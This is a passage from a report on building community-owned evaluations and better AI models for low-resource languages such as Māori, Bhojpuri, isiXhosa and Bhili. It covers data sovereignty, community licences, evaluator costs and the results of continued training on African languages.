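Te Taumata is nearly three times as long, which partly explains its larger vocabulary. It also gives separate scores for different kinds of speech. The score that matters most to the station covers four people born before 1930, who grew up with little English at home. Others cover younger first-language speakers, people who learned Māori later, New Zealand English, and speech that mixes the two languages. One version of the station's model improved on the elders' speech but got slightly worse on younger first-language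 speakers and mixed speech. The team accepted this trade-off, which a single average would have hidden.

The model's word error rate on Te Taumata fell from 27% to 10%. As the model improved on the elders' speech, it got steadily worse on FLEURS, so a team relying on FLEURS would have thought its work was failing. Duncan and colleagues suggest that FLEURS lacks speech like the elders'. The model may also have become worse at transcribing formal Māori read aloud, which some users need. The archive supplied both test recordings and training data, so an outsider would want to know whether any speaker appears in both.

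Outsiders cannot easily find out, because Te Hiku does not release the test. Duncan and colleagues say they made it for their own language community and want to protect that community's sovereignty, but they share tools and tests with other Māori speech researchers who approach them. They also acknowledge that the test favours the dialect of the far north, and that men dominate the mixed-language recordings because they do most of the speaking at the gatherings the station recorded.

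### Data sovereignty and the CARE principles

Data sovereignty is a community's authority over the collection, storage and use of data about it or from it. It goes beyond privacy, which protects individuals. A recording may reveal nothing private about a speaker and still contain songs or family histories that her tribe regards as shared property.

The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are the best-known statement of what this authority involves. They complement the older FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The last column of the table below shows how the CARE principles apply to tests.

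| Principle | Meaning | What it could require of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The community gains from the use of its data | Results that help speakers choose or improve a tool |
| Authority to control | The community governs its data | A power to refuse, restrict or withdraw the test |
| Responsibility | Users of the data support the community and account for what they do | Training for local evaluators and reports back to them |
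| Ethics | The community's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage | A check for harms as speakers themselves see them |

These principles have no legal force of their own. Te Kotahi Research Institute (2024) notes that the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights supports such claims but creates no direct way to enforce them. Contracts can be more effective. Te Māngai Pāho, a New Zealand public funder of Māori media, defines Māori data sovereignty in the August 2026 version of its contract terms, *Standard Terms and Conditions* (2026).

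### A community licence, clause by clause

A licence lets the owner of a dataset set conditions on how others use it. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, argue that ordinary open licences are unfair because they treat all users alike. A start-up in Nigeria and a global technology company get the same data, but only the global company has the computers and money to turn it quickly into a product. To address this, Okorie, Omino and their collaborators drafted the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) in 2024, whose terms depend on where the user is.

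The table is based on *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary by CIPIT, a Kenyan law centre that took part in the project. The last column shows how the licence would apply to a hypothetical Bhojpuri test.

| Section | Main terms | Effect on a Bhojpuri test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definitions | The standard recipient is a citizen and resident of a developing country | A researcher in Patna qualifies |
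| 2. Rights | Recipients may use, change and share the data free of charge within developing countries | She can add questions and send the test to Nairobi |
| 3. Credit | Users keep the names and notices that the provider supplied | The question writers stay credited |
| 3. Sharing | Adapted versions carry the same or a compatible licence, and senders check where recipients are before exporting them to richer countries | She cannot put her version under looser terms |
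| 3. Benefits | Users outside developing countries pay or provide another benefit before using the data | A company in California must first offer, say, a fee or computing time |
| 4. Liability | The provider does not guarantee the data | Users bear the risk of a wrong answer key |
| 5. Ending | A breach ends the user's rights, which can return if the user corrects it within 30 days | A company that used the test without paying has a month to put this right |

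It is less clear whether a business in Patna could use the test to build something for local customers. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell products based on the data, but only outside those countries. However, in *noodl*, an analysis for the Mozilla Foundation, Tarkowski (2026) finds no general restriction on commercial use in the licence. Because these readings conflict, the business would need legal advice. Tarkowski also points out that Chinese companies owe no benefits, because the licence counts every country below the World Bank's high-income group as developing.

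As of April 2026, only one dataset used the NOODL licence, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language. Nobody knows how a community would enforce the licence against a large company. Enforcement would be especially hard for a test set, because existing methods for detecting leaked test items often miss them in low-resource languages. Some communities cannot use a licence at all because they do not hold the copyright to the material. Local Contexts' *TK Licenses* describes a scheme whose designers began drafting licences for Indigenous communities in 2008, but found that this lack of copyright was the more urgent problem.

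The South African company Lelapa AI favours a simpler rule. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) applies the company's licence to ten hours of isiXhosa speech. The licence lets anyone use the data for research, but businesses must pay unless they have their headquarters in Africa or their largest shareholders are African. All proceeds must go towards new data in isiXhosa or, if the partners agree, another African language.

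### Open and closed tests

When a test is public, outsiders can find its mistakes. Researchers discovered the broken Icelandic questions and the program that misread French numbers this way, and Te Hiku could examine FLEURS only because its makers had published it. Developers are also more likely to use a public test, because they can run it without asking anyone. With a closed test, everyone else has to trust the owner's scores. It is also reasonable to ask that publicly funded work be open, and a New Zealand ministry funded Te Hiku's work.

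For Te Hiku, though, publication would mean giving away elders' accounts of their upbringing, traditional painkilling plants and going to war. It would also give away good training data. Rajab and colleagues cut a public speech model's word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0% by training it further on less than eight hours of isiXhosa recordings, although they measured this on only 40 minutes of speech. A company could use Te Taumata's ten hours to build a product and sell it back to Māori. Te Hiku couldn't undo publication once others had copied the file. Keeping the test private also guards against contamination.

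Owners can let others check a test without publishing all of it. They can release the method, the scoring rules and a few sample items, and let an auditor whom the community accepts inspect the rest. They can also run the models themselves. Te Hiku compared its model with OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS. Anyone can download both, so such a comparison does not require sending recordings to either company. Test items are harder to keep private when a model is available only online, because every item goes to the developer's servers.

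Whether to publish a test depends on what is in it. Questions about how to keep milk fresh reveal little about anyone, so the benefits of publishing most of them probably outweigh the risk of leaks. There is a much stronger case for keeping a test closed if it contains recordings of named elders.

### The shortage of qualified evaluators

A community that owns its test still needs people to grade the answers. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, a survey of research since 2014, Marivate (2026) argues that developers can scale up models faster than language communities can supply people to evaluate them. Judging a model's advice or storytelling takes deep knowledge of the language and the culture, and for many languages few people with that knowledge are available.

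Marivate reports that at least 150 of Africa's 2,144 languages have some form of speech recognition, 64 appear in *AfroBench* and 20 are in a regional language model. Marivate also reports that leading test collections cover 36 of about 1,300 indigenous languages in Southeast Asia, 29 of about 800 languages in South Asia and fewer than 25 of over 1,000 indigenous languages in the Americas.

These figures show that most languages lack tests, but not why. They do not measure how many qualified speakers there are, how much time they have or what pay would attract them. A lack of funding or interest could produce the same counts. The African figures also do not clearly show that models cover more languages than tests do, since *AfroBench* covers more languages than the regional model.

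Marivate interprets the shortage as a result of underpaid work and outside control of data, and concludes that it casts doubt on much of the progress that researchers report. He chose representative papers instead of searching systematically, drew mostly on African examples, and states that he is an active member of the research community he describes. His argument fits some of the evidence from other studies, such as the Igbo study that relied on one linguist's ratings. But Samiksha found enough raters for ten major Indian languages. Bhojpuri also has plenty of speakers, so a test in Bhojpuri would more likely run short of money and training than of people. For a language with a few dozen elderly speakers, the limit may be the speakers' time.

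### What a modest test costs

Suppose a team in Patna wants 500 Bhojpuri questions and ratings of three models' answers, with two people rating each answer. This example uses pay rates from Samiksha's 2025 healthcare pilot, in which Hamna and colleagues paid 10 rupees for each question written and 20 for each answer evaluated. The quantities and all other rates are assumptions.

| Task | Quantity | Rate (rupees) | Source of rate | Cost (rupees) |
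|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing questions, allowing for 100 rejects | 600 | 10 | Pilot | 6,000 |
| Reviewing questions | 600 | 20 | Assumed | 12,000 |
| Rating 1,500 answers twice | 3,000 | 20 | Pilot | 60,000 |
| Third rating where two people disagree (20% of answers) | 300 | 20 | Pilot | 6,000 |
| Training 20 people for 4 hours each | 80 hours | 300 | Assumed | 24,000 |
| Interviewing five local organisations for 3 hours each | 15 hours | 1,000 | Assumed | 15,000 |
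| Expert check of 150 answers, 10 minutes each | 25 hours | 1,500 | Assumed | 37,500 |
| Coordinator | 3 months | 50,000 | Assumed | 150,000 |
| Total | | | | 310,500 |

At an assumed 90 rupees to the dollar, this comes to $3,450. The coordinator accounts for almost half, and the tasks paid at the pilot's rates make up less than a quarter. The total leaves out office costs, software and the researchers' own salaries.

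The pilot's rates may be too low. If a good question takes ten minutes to write, a writer paid 10 rupees for it earns 60 rupees an hour. A rater who takes ten minutes per answer earns 120. The NeurIPS conference's code of ethics requires at least the minimum wage of the country where the work is done, so a team should time a few tasks before setting its rates. Paying writers and raters 300 rupees an hour would raise the total to 433,500 rupees, or about $4,800.

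The questions can be reused for years, but people have to rate each new model's answers. At the pilot's rates, adding a fourth model would cost 34,500 rupees, including the expert check, and require about 183 hours of rating. Marivate's argument is most convincing here, because developers release new models every few months. He discusses item response theory, a statistical method for finding the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones, so that people can rate fewer answers. But the method needs a fair number of ratings to begin with.

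### Criticisms of participation

A community can help build a dataset and still gain nothing from it. Okorie and Omino illustrate this with a story based on conversations with African researchers, not a documented case. A group builds data in 20 languages, its funder releases the data without conditions, and a global company turns it into a translation tool that the contributors' own schools cannot afford. Lelapa AI's approach is to reinvest licence fees. Rajab and colleagues project that this could expand their dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year, assuming monthly revenue that starts at 1% of the original cost and grows by 20% a quarter. At the original cost per hour, that revenue would pay for only about 1.6 more hours, so the projection does not seem to follow from the assumptions. It is safer to agree on a benefit that does not depend on sales, such as a working tool like Te Hiku's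 transcription software.

Unpaid expertise is a common and fair complaint. The five health organisations that advised the Samiksha pilot received no payment, and *Global PIQA*'s writers worked for co-authorship. Some people gladly volunteer, but those who cannot afford to work for free drop out, which affects whose questions are in the test. Teams can budget for advice, as in the example above, and publish what they paid. NOODL's designers also offer a "split sheet" on which contributors record who did what and agree on their shares at the start.

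Participants may not be typical of their community. Marivate warns that worldwide projects tend to recruit emigrants and people who are often online. Hamna and colleagues cite a finding by Hall and colleagues that people living outside a region were more likely to accept exaggerated or stereotypical pictures of it as representative. Teams can set quotas for residence, age and schooling, recruit through local groups, and drop unnecessary technical requirements. Rajab and colleagues let people record on whatever device they had, including a phone, and heard no substantial difference in quality.

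Communities also disagree about what counts as good language. When some isiXhosa readers said numbers in English, as many speakers do, Rajab and colleagues told them to use isiXhosa numerals, to preserve forms that are falling out of use. Te Hiku's emphasis on elders is a similar choice. Both choices are reasonable for reviving or protecting a language, but a model that scores well by such a standard may still handle teenagers' language poorly. Marivate objects to treating disagreement between raters as noise and averaging it away. A team can instead report separate scores for each group, as Te Hiku does, and publish individual ratings if the raters consent.

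A team can also consult people without giving them any power. In the published extracts of Lelapa AI's commercial agreement, the proceeds go to one of the two partners and there is no mention of a vote for isiXhosa speakers. The NOODL licence lets a dataset's provider decide what benefit to ask for and, as Tarkowski notes, does not require the provider to involve the community in that decision. By contrast, the Dholuo dataset's makers held workshops where contributors helped design the sharing rules and chose the licence. Such a choice means little unless people understand the options. Okorie found at one workshop that many language researchers were using open licences without fully understanding them, so speakers with no legal or technical training will need a careful explanation.

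### Communities that do not want the technology

Consent includes the option to refuse. Duncan and colleagues criticise a "saviour" complex among technologists who want to cover every language, whether or not its speakers have asked. They also warn that public datasets spread bad grammar, because anyone can reproduce the sentences. In a language with few fluent speakers and many learners, a confident-sounding chatbot could teach mistakes faster than elders can correct them. Other people fear that their data will be used against them. According to Okorie and Omino, some African farmers hesitate to let AI developers map their fields, because the maps could help someone take their land.

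Some groups want the technology but do not accept the terms available. Rajab and colleagues describe a project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a variety of Oshiwambo, with English translations. The team did not release them because it could not find an African-centred licence that would benefit the people who made them.

If a community refuses a test, a model may still answer in its language, having learned some of it from the web, and nobody can warn users how often those answers are wrong. Marivate also worries that researchers may become so anxious about doing harm that they avoid low-resource languages altogether. These are good reasons to ask a community for its consent, and to ask again later, but not to overrule its answer.

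A council that represents a few hundred speakers can plausibly give or refuse consent for all of them, but no organisation could do so for 50 million Bhojpuri speakers. For a language that large, consent has to come from each contributor, who should be able to withdraw a question or recording while the test is still private. Withdrawal is practically impossible after publication, and contributors need to know this before they begin.

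## From community tests to better models

A community's test can show where a model fails, but the model improves only if someone who can train it acts on the result. Suppose speakers report that a model told a Bhojpuri speaker to put her milk in the refrigerator during a power cut. The developer would have to find the cause, gather data, train the model, retest it on new questions and decide whether to release it, and the work could stall at any step.

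### From a bad answer to a release

The same bad answer can have several causes, and a tester can often separate them by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Likely fault if the answer improves | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in English, with the same details | Weak Bhojpuri, or facts the model cannot recall in it | More Bhojpuri text and example answers |
| Add that the refrigerator is not working | A wrong assumption about her kitchen | Example answers that fit local circumstances |
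| Supply a page on keeping milk cool without power | A missing or unrecalled fact | Text on the subject, or a search tool |
| Send the question to the model without the product's filters and instructions | The product built around the model | A change to the product, with no training |

Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), guidance from an association of AI companies, recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because either may be at fault when safeguards fail in another language. Developers have trouble finding the cause of a failure when they receive only an average score. Samiksha's ratings are more useful because raters tick the specific faults they see.

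Gathering data can stall over money, consent or licences, especially for post-training, where speakers usually have to write the example answers. Training can then cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses earlier skills, often in other languages.

A team needs to retest the model on questions that nobody used in training. With 500 Bhojpuri questions, it might use 300 to find and fix faults and set aside the other 200 for testing from the start. Suppose the model answers 120 of those 200 acceptably before training and 140 after, with 30 answers improving and 10 getting worse. The gain is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so a much smaller improvement could go undetected. The Frontier Model Forum also advises replacing test items regularly.

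Releasing the model means accepting any losses that came with the gain, and a company whose customers mostly speak English may refuse a trade-off that a Bhojpuri speaker would welcome. Even a better model may not reach people. In 2025 South Africa's health department endorsed Self-Cav, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers young people's questions about HIV medication, sex and mental health. It works only in English, according to African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026). Improving a model's isiZulu won't help these users until the chatbot's makers offer it in isiZulu.

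### What more training did for 20 African languages

The most detailed before-and-after evidence comes from Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*. They continued pretraining open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba on about 26 billion tokens, mostly in the 20 African languages with the most text. They capped each language at roughly 1 billion tokens and went through the smaller collections up to four times. To limit forgetting, they included about 1 billion tokens each of English, French, Portuguese and Arabic. They also added code, mathematics and 324 million tokens that GPT-4.1 had translated from English.

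The African scores below are averages over seven tests. The English and French scores come from a different mix of tests, so each score can be compared only with its own starting point.

| Original model | African languages | English | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 → 49.4 | 68.1 → 60.6 | 55.0 → 49.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 → 58.8 | 76.9 → 71.2 | 66.5 → 64.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 → 59.1 | 78.1 → 78.7 | 73.9 → 71.0 |
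| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 → 63.6 | 83.4 → 79.9 | 76.7 → 74.1 |

Every model improved in the African languages, but Llama's English score fell by 7.5 points while Qwen 3 8B's did not fall. The Qwen models gained the most, although their original training included little text in African languages. Yu and colleagues conclude that the original model's general ability matters more than its earlier training in the languages.

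The benefit went mainly to the languages in the training text. In a later experiment with a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 4B, the average score for five languages (Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof) stayed at 32 after training on 20 other languages. When the team expanded the training to 50 languages, including those five, the average for the five rose to 48.6, and scores for the first 20 did not fall. This is encouraging for any language with enough text to include, but it also means that Ewe speakers cannot count on benefiting from work on Yoruba.

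### Better language, unmeasured culture

The gains were uneven across tasks. The table gives African-language scores for the best adapted model, with Google's larger Gemma 3 27B for comparison.

| Task | Qwen 3 14B | After African training | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 23.8 | 63.8 | 48.4 |
| Recognising a request | 41.8 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| School mathematics | 16.6 | 45.0 | 35.4 |
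| Reading | 50.7 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| Topic classification | 66.3 | 82.6 | 84.3 |
| Exam knowledge | 39.7 | 52.2 | 55.5 |
| Logical inference | 43.2 | 49.0 | 46.9 |

Scores rose by 40 points for translation and 36 for recognising requests, which both depend heavily on command of the language, but by less than 13 for exam knowledge. Much of the exam gain may come from better comprehension of the questions rather than more knowledge. Gemma 3 12B, which was already fairly good at reading African languages, hardly improved on the exam. Training it on text alone, without the code, mathematics and translations, raised its translation score by 13 points but lowered its exam score from 48.2 to 46.7.

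An earlier adaptation of Llama had similarly mixed results. Princeton University's *Lugha-Llama* reports gains of up to 8 points on the African exam questions, with the largest gain in Igbo. Yu and colleagues found that their own Llama model was far better than Lugha-Llama at translation and mathematics but no better on the exam.

None of the seven tests measures cultural competence, and the exam is a translation of American questions. The results therefore don't show whether the adapted models know more about Yoruba kinship or give advice that fits a household in Kano. The African web text may well have taught them some of this. The translated pages, which cover subjects such as food and health, could instead teach a model to describe in good Yoruba how English speakers cook and eat. A team could check at little expense by running a test like the Igbo one on a model before and after training.

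The adapted models are also not ready to advise anyone, because Yu and colleagues did no post-training. They describe the lack of good example instructions in African languages as a bottleneck to deploying such models.

### AfirkaLLM and the Bhili model

AfirkaLLM, the University of Pretoria project that enlarged Common Crawl's African text, also trains models. The team draws its training mix for 40 languages from a pool of 256, and its experiment varies how evenly the mix is divided among them. Data Science for Social Impact planned to describe the experiment in the second of four articles. The first article, about the data, gives no model scores, so the extra web pages are evidence of a better supply of text but not of a better model.

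The pool shows the limits of the AfriqueLLM recipe. Its 173 smallest languages have about 19 million tokens between them, while AfriqueLLM had 92 million for Tswana alone, the smallest of its 20 languages. Token counts from different tokenisers are not exactly comparable, but no sampling method could make up a difference of that size.

Bhili has little written material online, so speakers made the data themselves. About 10.4 million people in western and central India speak it, according to *AdiBhashaa* (2025), a translation project for four tribal languages. Karya worked with more than 400 speakers and the district administration of Nandurbar, in Maharashtra, to produce translations between Marathi and Dehwali Bhili. The *Dehwali Bhili Translations dataset* page on AIKosh, the Indian government's data site, calls the result the country's first tribal language model in Bhili. It is now part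 of MahaVISTAAR AI, a farming app that the state government supports.

This project reached release, which many do not. But its presence in an app does not show how often a Bhili-speaking farmer gets a correct answer, or whether the advice suits her land and budget. Measuring the gain in language would require comparing translations of the same sentences before and after training, using sentences left out of the training data. Singh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) have built a separate collection of 110,000 sentences in Bhili, Hindi and English that could supply some of these test sentences, if its Bhili is close enough to the Dehwali variety. Testing cultural fit would require farmers to judge the advice itself.

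AIKosh also offers Bhili farming data from the project under a licence that lets anyone use it, including commercially, if they credit the makers. A global developer could therefore use the data to add Bhili to its own models without owing the speakers anything beyond that credit.

### Anthropic's farming and law tests

When it opened an office in Bengaluru in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests of locally relevant tasks in areas such as agriculture and law. Experts from two Indian non-profits, Digital Green and Adalat AI, would help. Anthropic promised to use the work in improving future models and said it intended to publish the tests.

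Karya's *Evaluating AI Across Agriculture and Law Using Community and Expert Input* describes the evaluation as under way. Its totals for ratings, models and languages match those of the 2024 study *Pariksha*, so they probably do not describe the new tests. The page gives no scores for agriculture or law.

Anthropic had begun gathering better training data in ten Indian languages about six months before the announcement. It reports that this improved its models but gives no figures. The data work came before the new tests, so the tests cannot have caused those gains. Claude Fable 5.1's high score on the Indian test MILU also doesn't show whether the partnership changed anything. Better evidence would be scores for two successive Claude models on the same farming and law questions, with an account of what Anthropic changed between the models.

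### The New Delhi commitments

Three days after Anthropic's announcement, India's technology minister presented the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at an international AI summit. According to *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, the companies that joined include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, along with the Indian firms Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

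Under one of the two commitments, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", companies will work with governments and local organisations to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for testing in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, as reported in IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The companies can choose their own tools and methods.

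The commitment is voluntary. As reported, it is a promise to help build tests, and it does not list languages, set a minimum score or require anyone to fix the problems the tests find. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, describe it somewhat more strongly, as a nonbinding requirement that developers conduct multilingual evaluations. They welcome it but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise, and want companies to publish detailed results and tell communities what has improved.

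The commitments contain one deadline, which The Asia Group says applies to the other pledge, to publish data on how people use AI by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing schemes such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework. In its July guidance, the Frontier Model Forum cites the multilingual pledge and notes that most safety benchmarks still cover only 10 to 20 languages. The guidance offers advice on testing but no results that would show whether companies have kept the pledge.

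### The coalition's five-year goal

The coalition that the Gates Foundation launched in September 2026 aims to enable the 3.4 billion people whose languages current models under-represent to use AI tools "in their own language and voice" within five years. In the first year, the foundation and its partners intend to speed up work on open language data, on benchmarks that track progress towards the goal, on turning data into working tools, and on safeguards for privacy, consent and data sovereignty.

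The joint statement says that AI should work well enough for speakers to accomplish what matters to them, but it sets no score or error rate. A speech tool that got every third word wrong would be usable in a loose sense. What the goal means will therefore depend on which benchmarks are chosen, and speakers have a strong interest in helping choose them. The promise of open data for every builder is also in some tension with the promise to respect data sovereignty.

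The partners have promised to report milestones as they reach them, but three months is too short to expect many. The long list of partners is a sign of support rather than a result. It does not include Alibaba, whose Qwen models responded best to training on African languages.

### Regional models or better global ones

Some researchers and governments would rather have models built for their region than wait for global companies to improve theirs. The AfriqueLLM results partly support this preference. The adapted 14-billion-parameter Qwen averaged 63.6 in African languages, against 60.7 for Gemma 3 27B, which is nearly twice its size. But Gemma scored higher on four of the seven tasks, and Qwen's lead shrinks to 0.8 points when translation is excluded. In *AfroBench*, GPT-4o, a global model from 2024, scored about 11 points higher than the adapted model on African exam questions and 12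 points higher on mathematics, although the languages and prompts differed.

A global developer's next release can also match much of a regional project's gain. The original Qwen 3 4B scored 31.5 in the 20 African languages, and African training raised its score to 54.9. Alibaba's next version, Qwen 3.5 4B, scored 46.0 without that training, which is about 60% of the gain. Training the newer model on African text still added 11 points, but Yu and colleagues had to repeat the work to get them. They used up to 64 high-end graphics chips, more than many universities can obtain.

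Cost and control are two arguments for regional models. NileAGI, which works on models for places with slow or expensive internet, tested eight small open models on 2,569 Swahili school questions and found that size alone could not explain their ranking. A school can therefore sometimes choose a cheaper model without getting worse answers. Bhatia and colleagues suggest smaller models for groups of related languages, which fits the finding that closely related languages help each other most. Some governments also want to depend less on foreign companies. However, Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026) points out that India and the European Union still rely on chips and cloud services that a few American firms largely control. AfriqueLLM also depends on foreign companies continuing to release open models.

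Whether to press global developers for improvements or build a local model probably depends on the language. The best global models already score well on some tests in Hausa and Yoruba, so pressing their developers to fix particular faults may help more people than building a rival. Tulu, which has about 2 million speakers in southern India, first needs more data. According to Rest of World, the developer Amrith Shenava found almost no digital data in Tulu and began collecting speech and text from teachers, homemakers and Tulu speakers abroad. He wants the data for a local model, but a global developer would need the same data to improve its model's Tulu.
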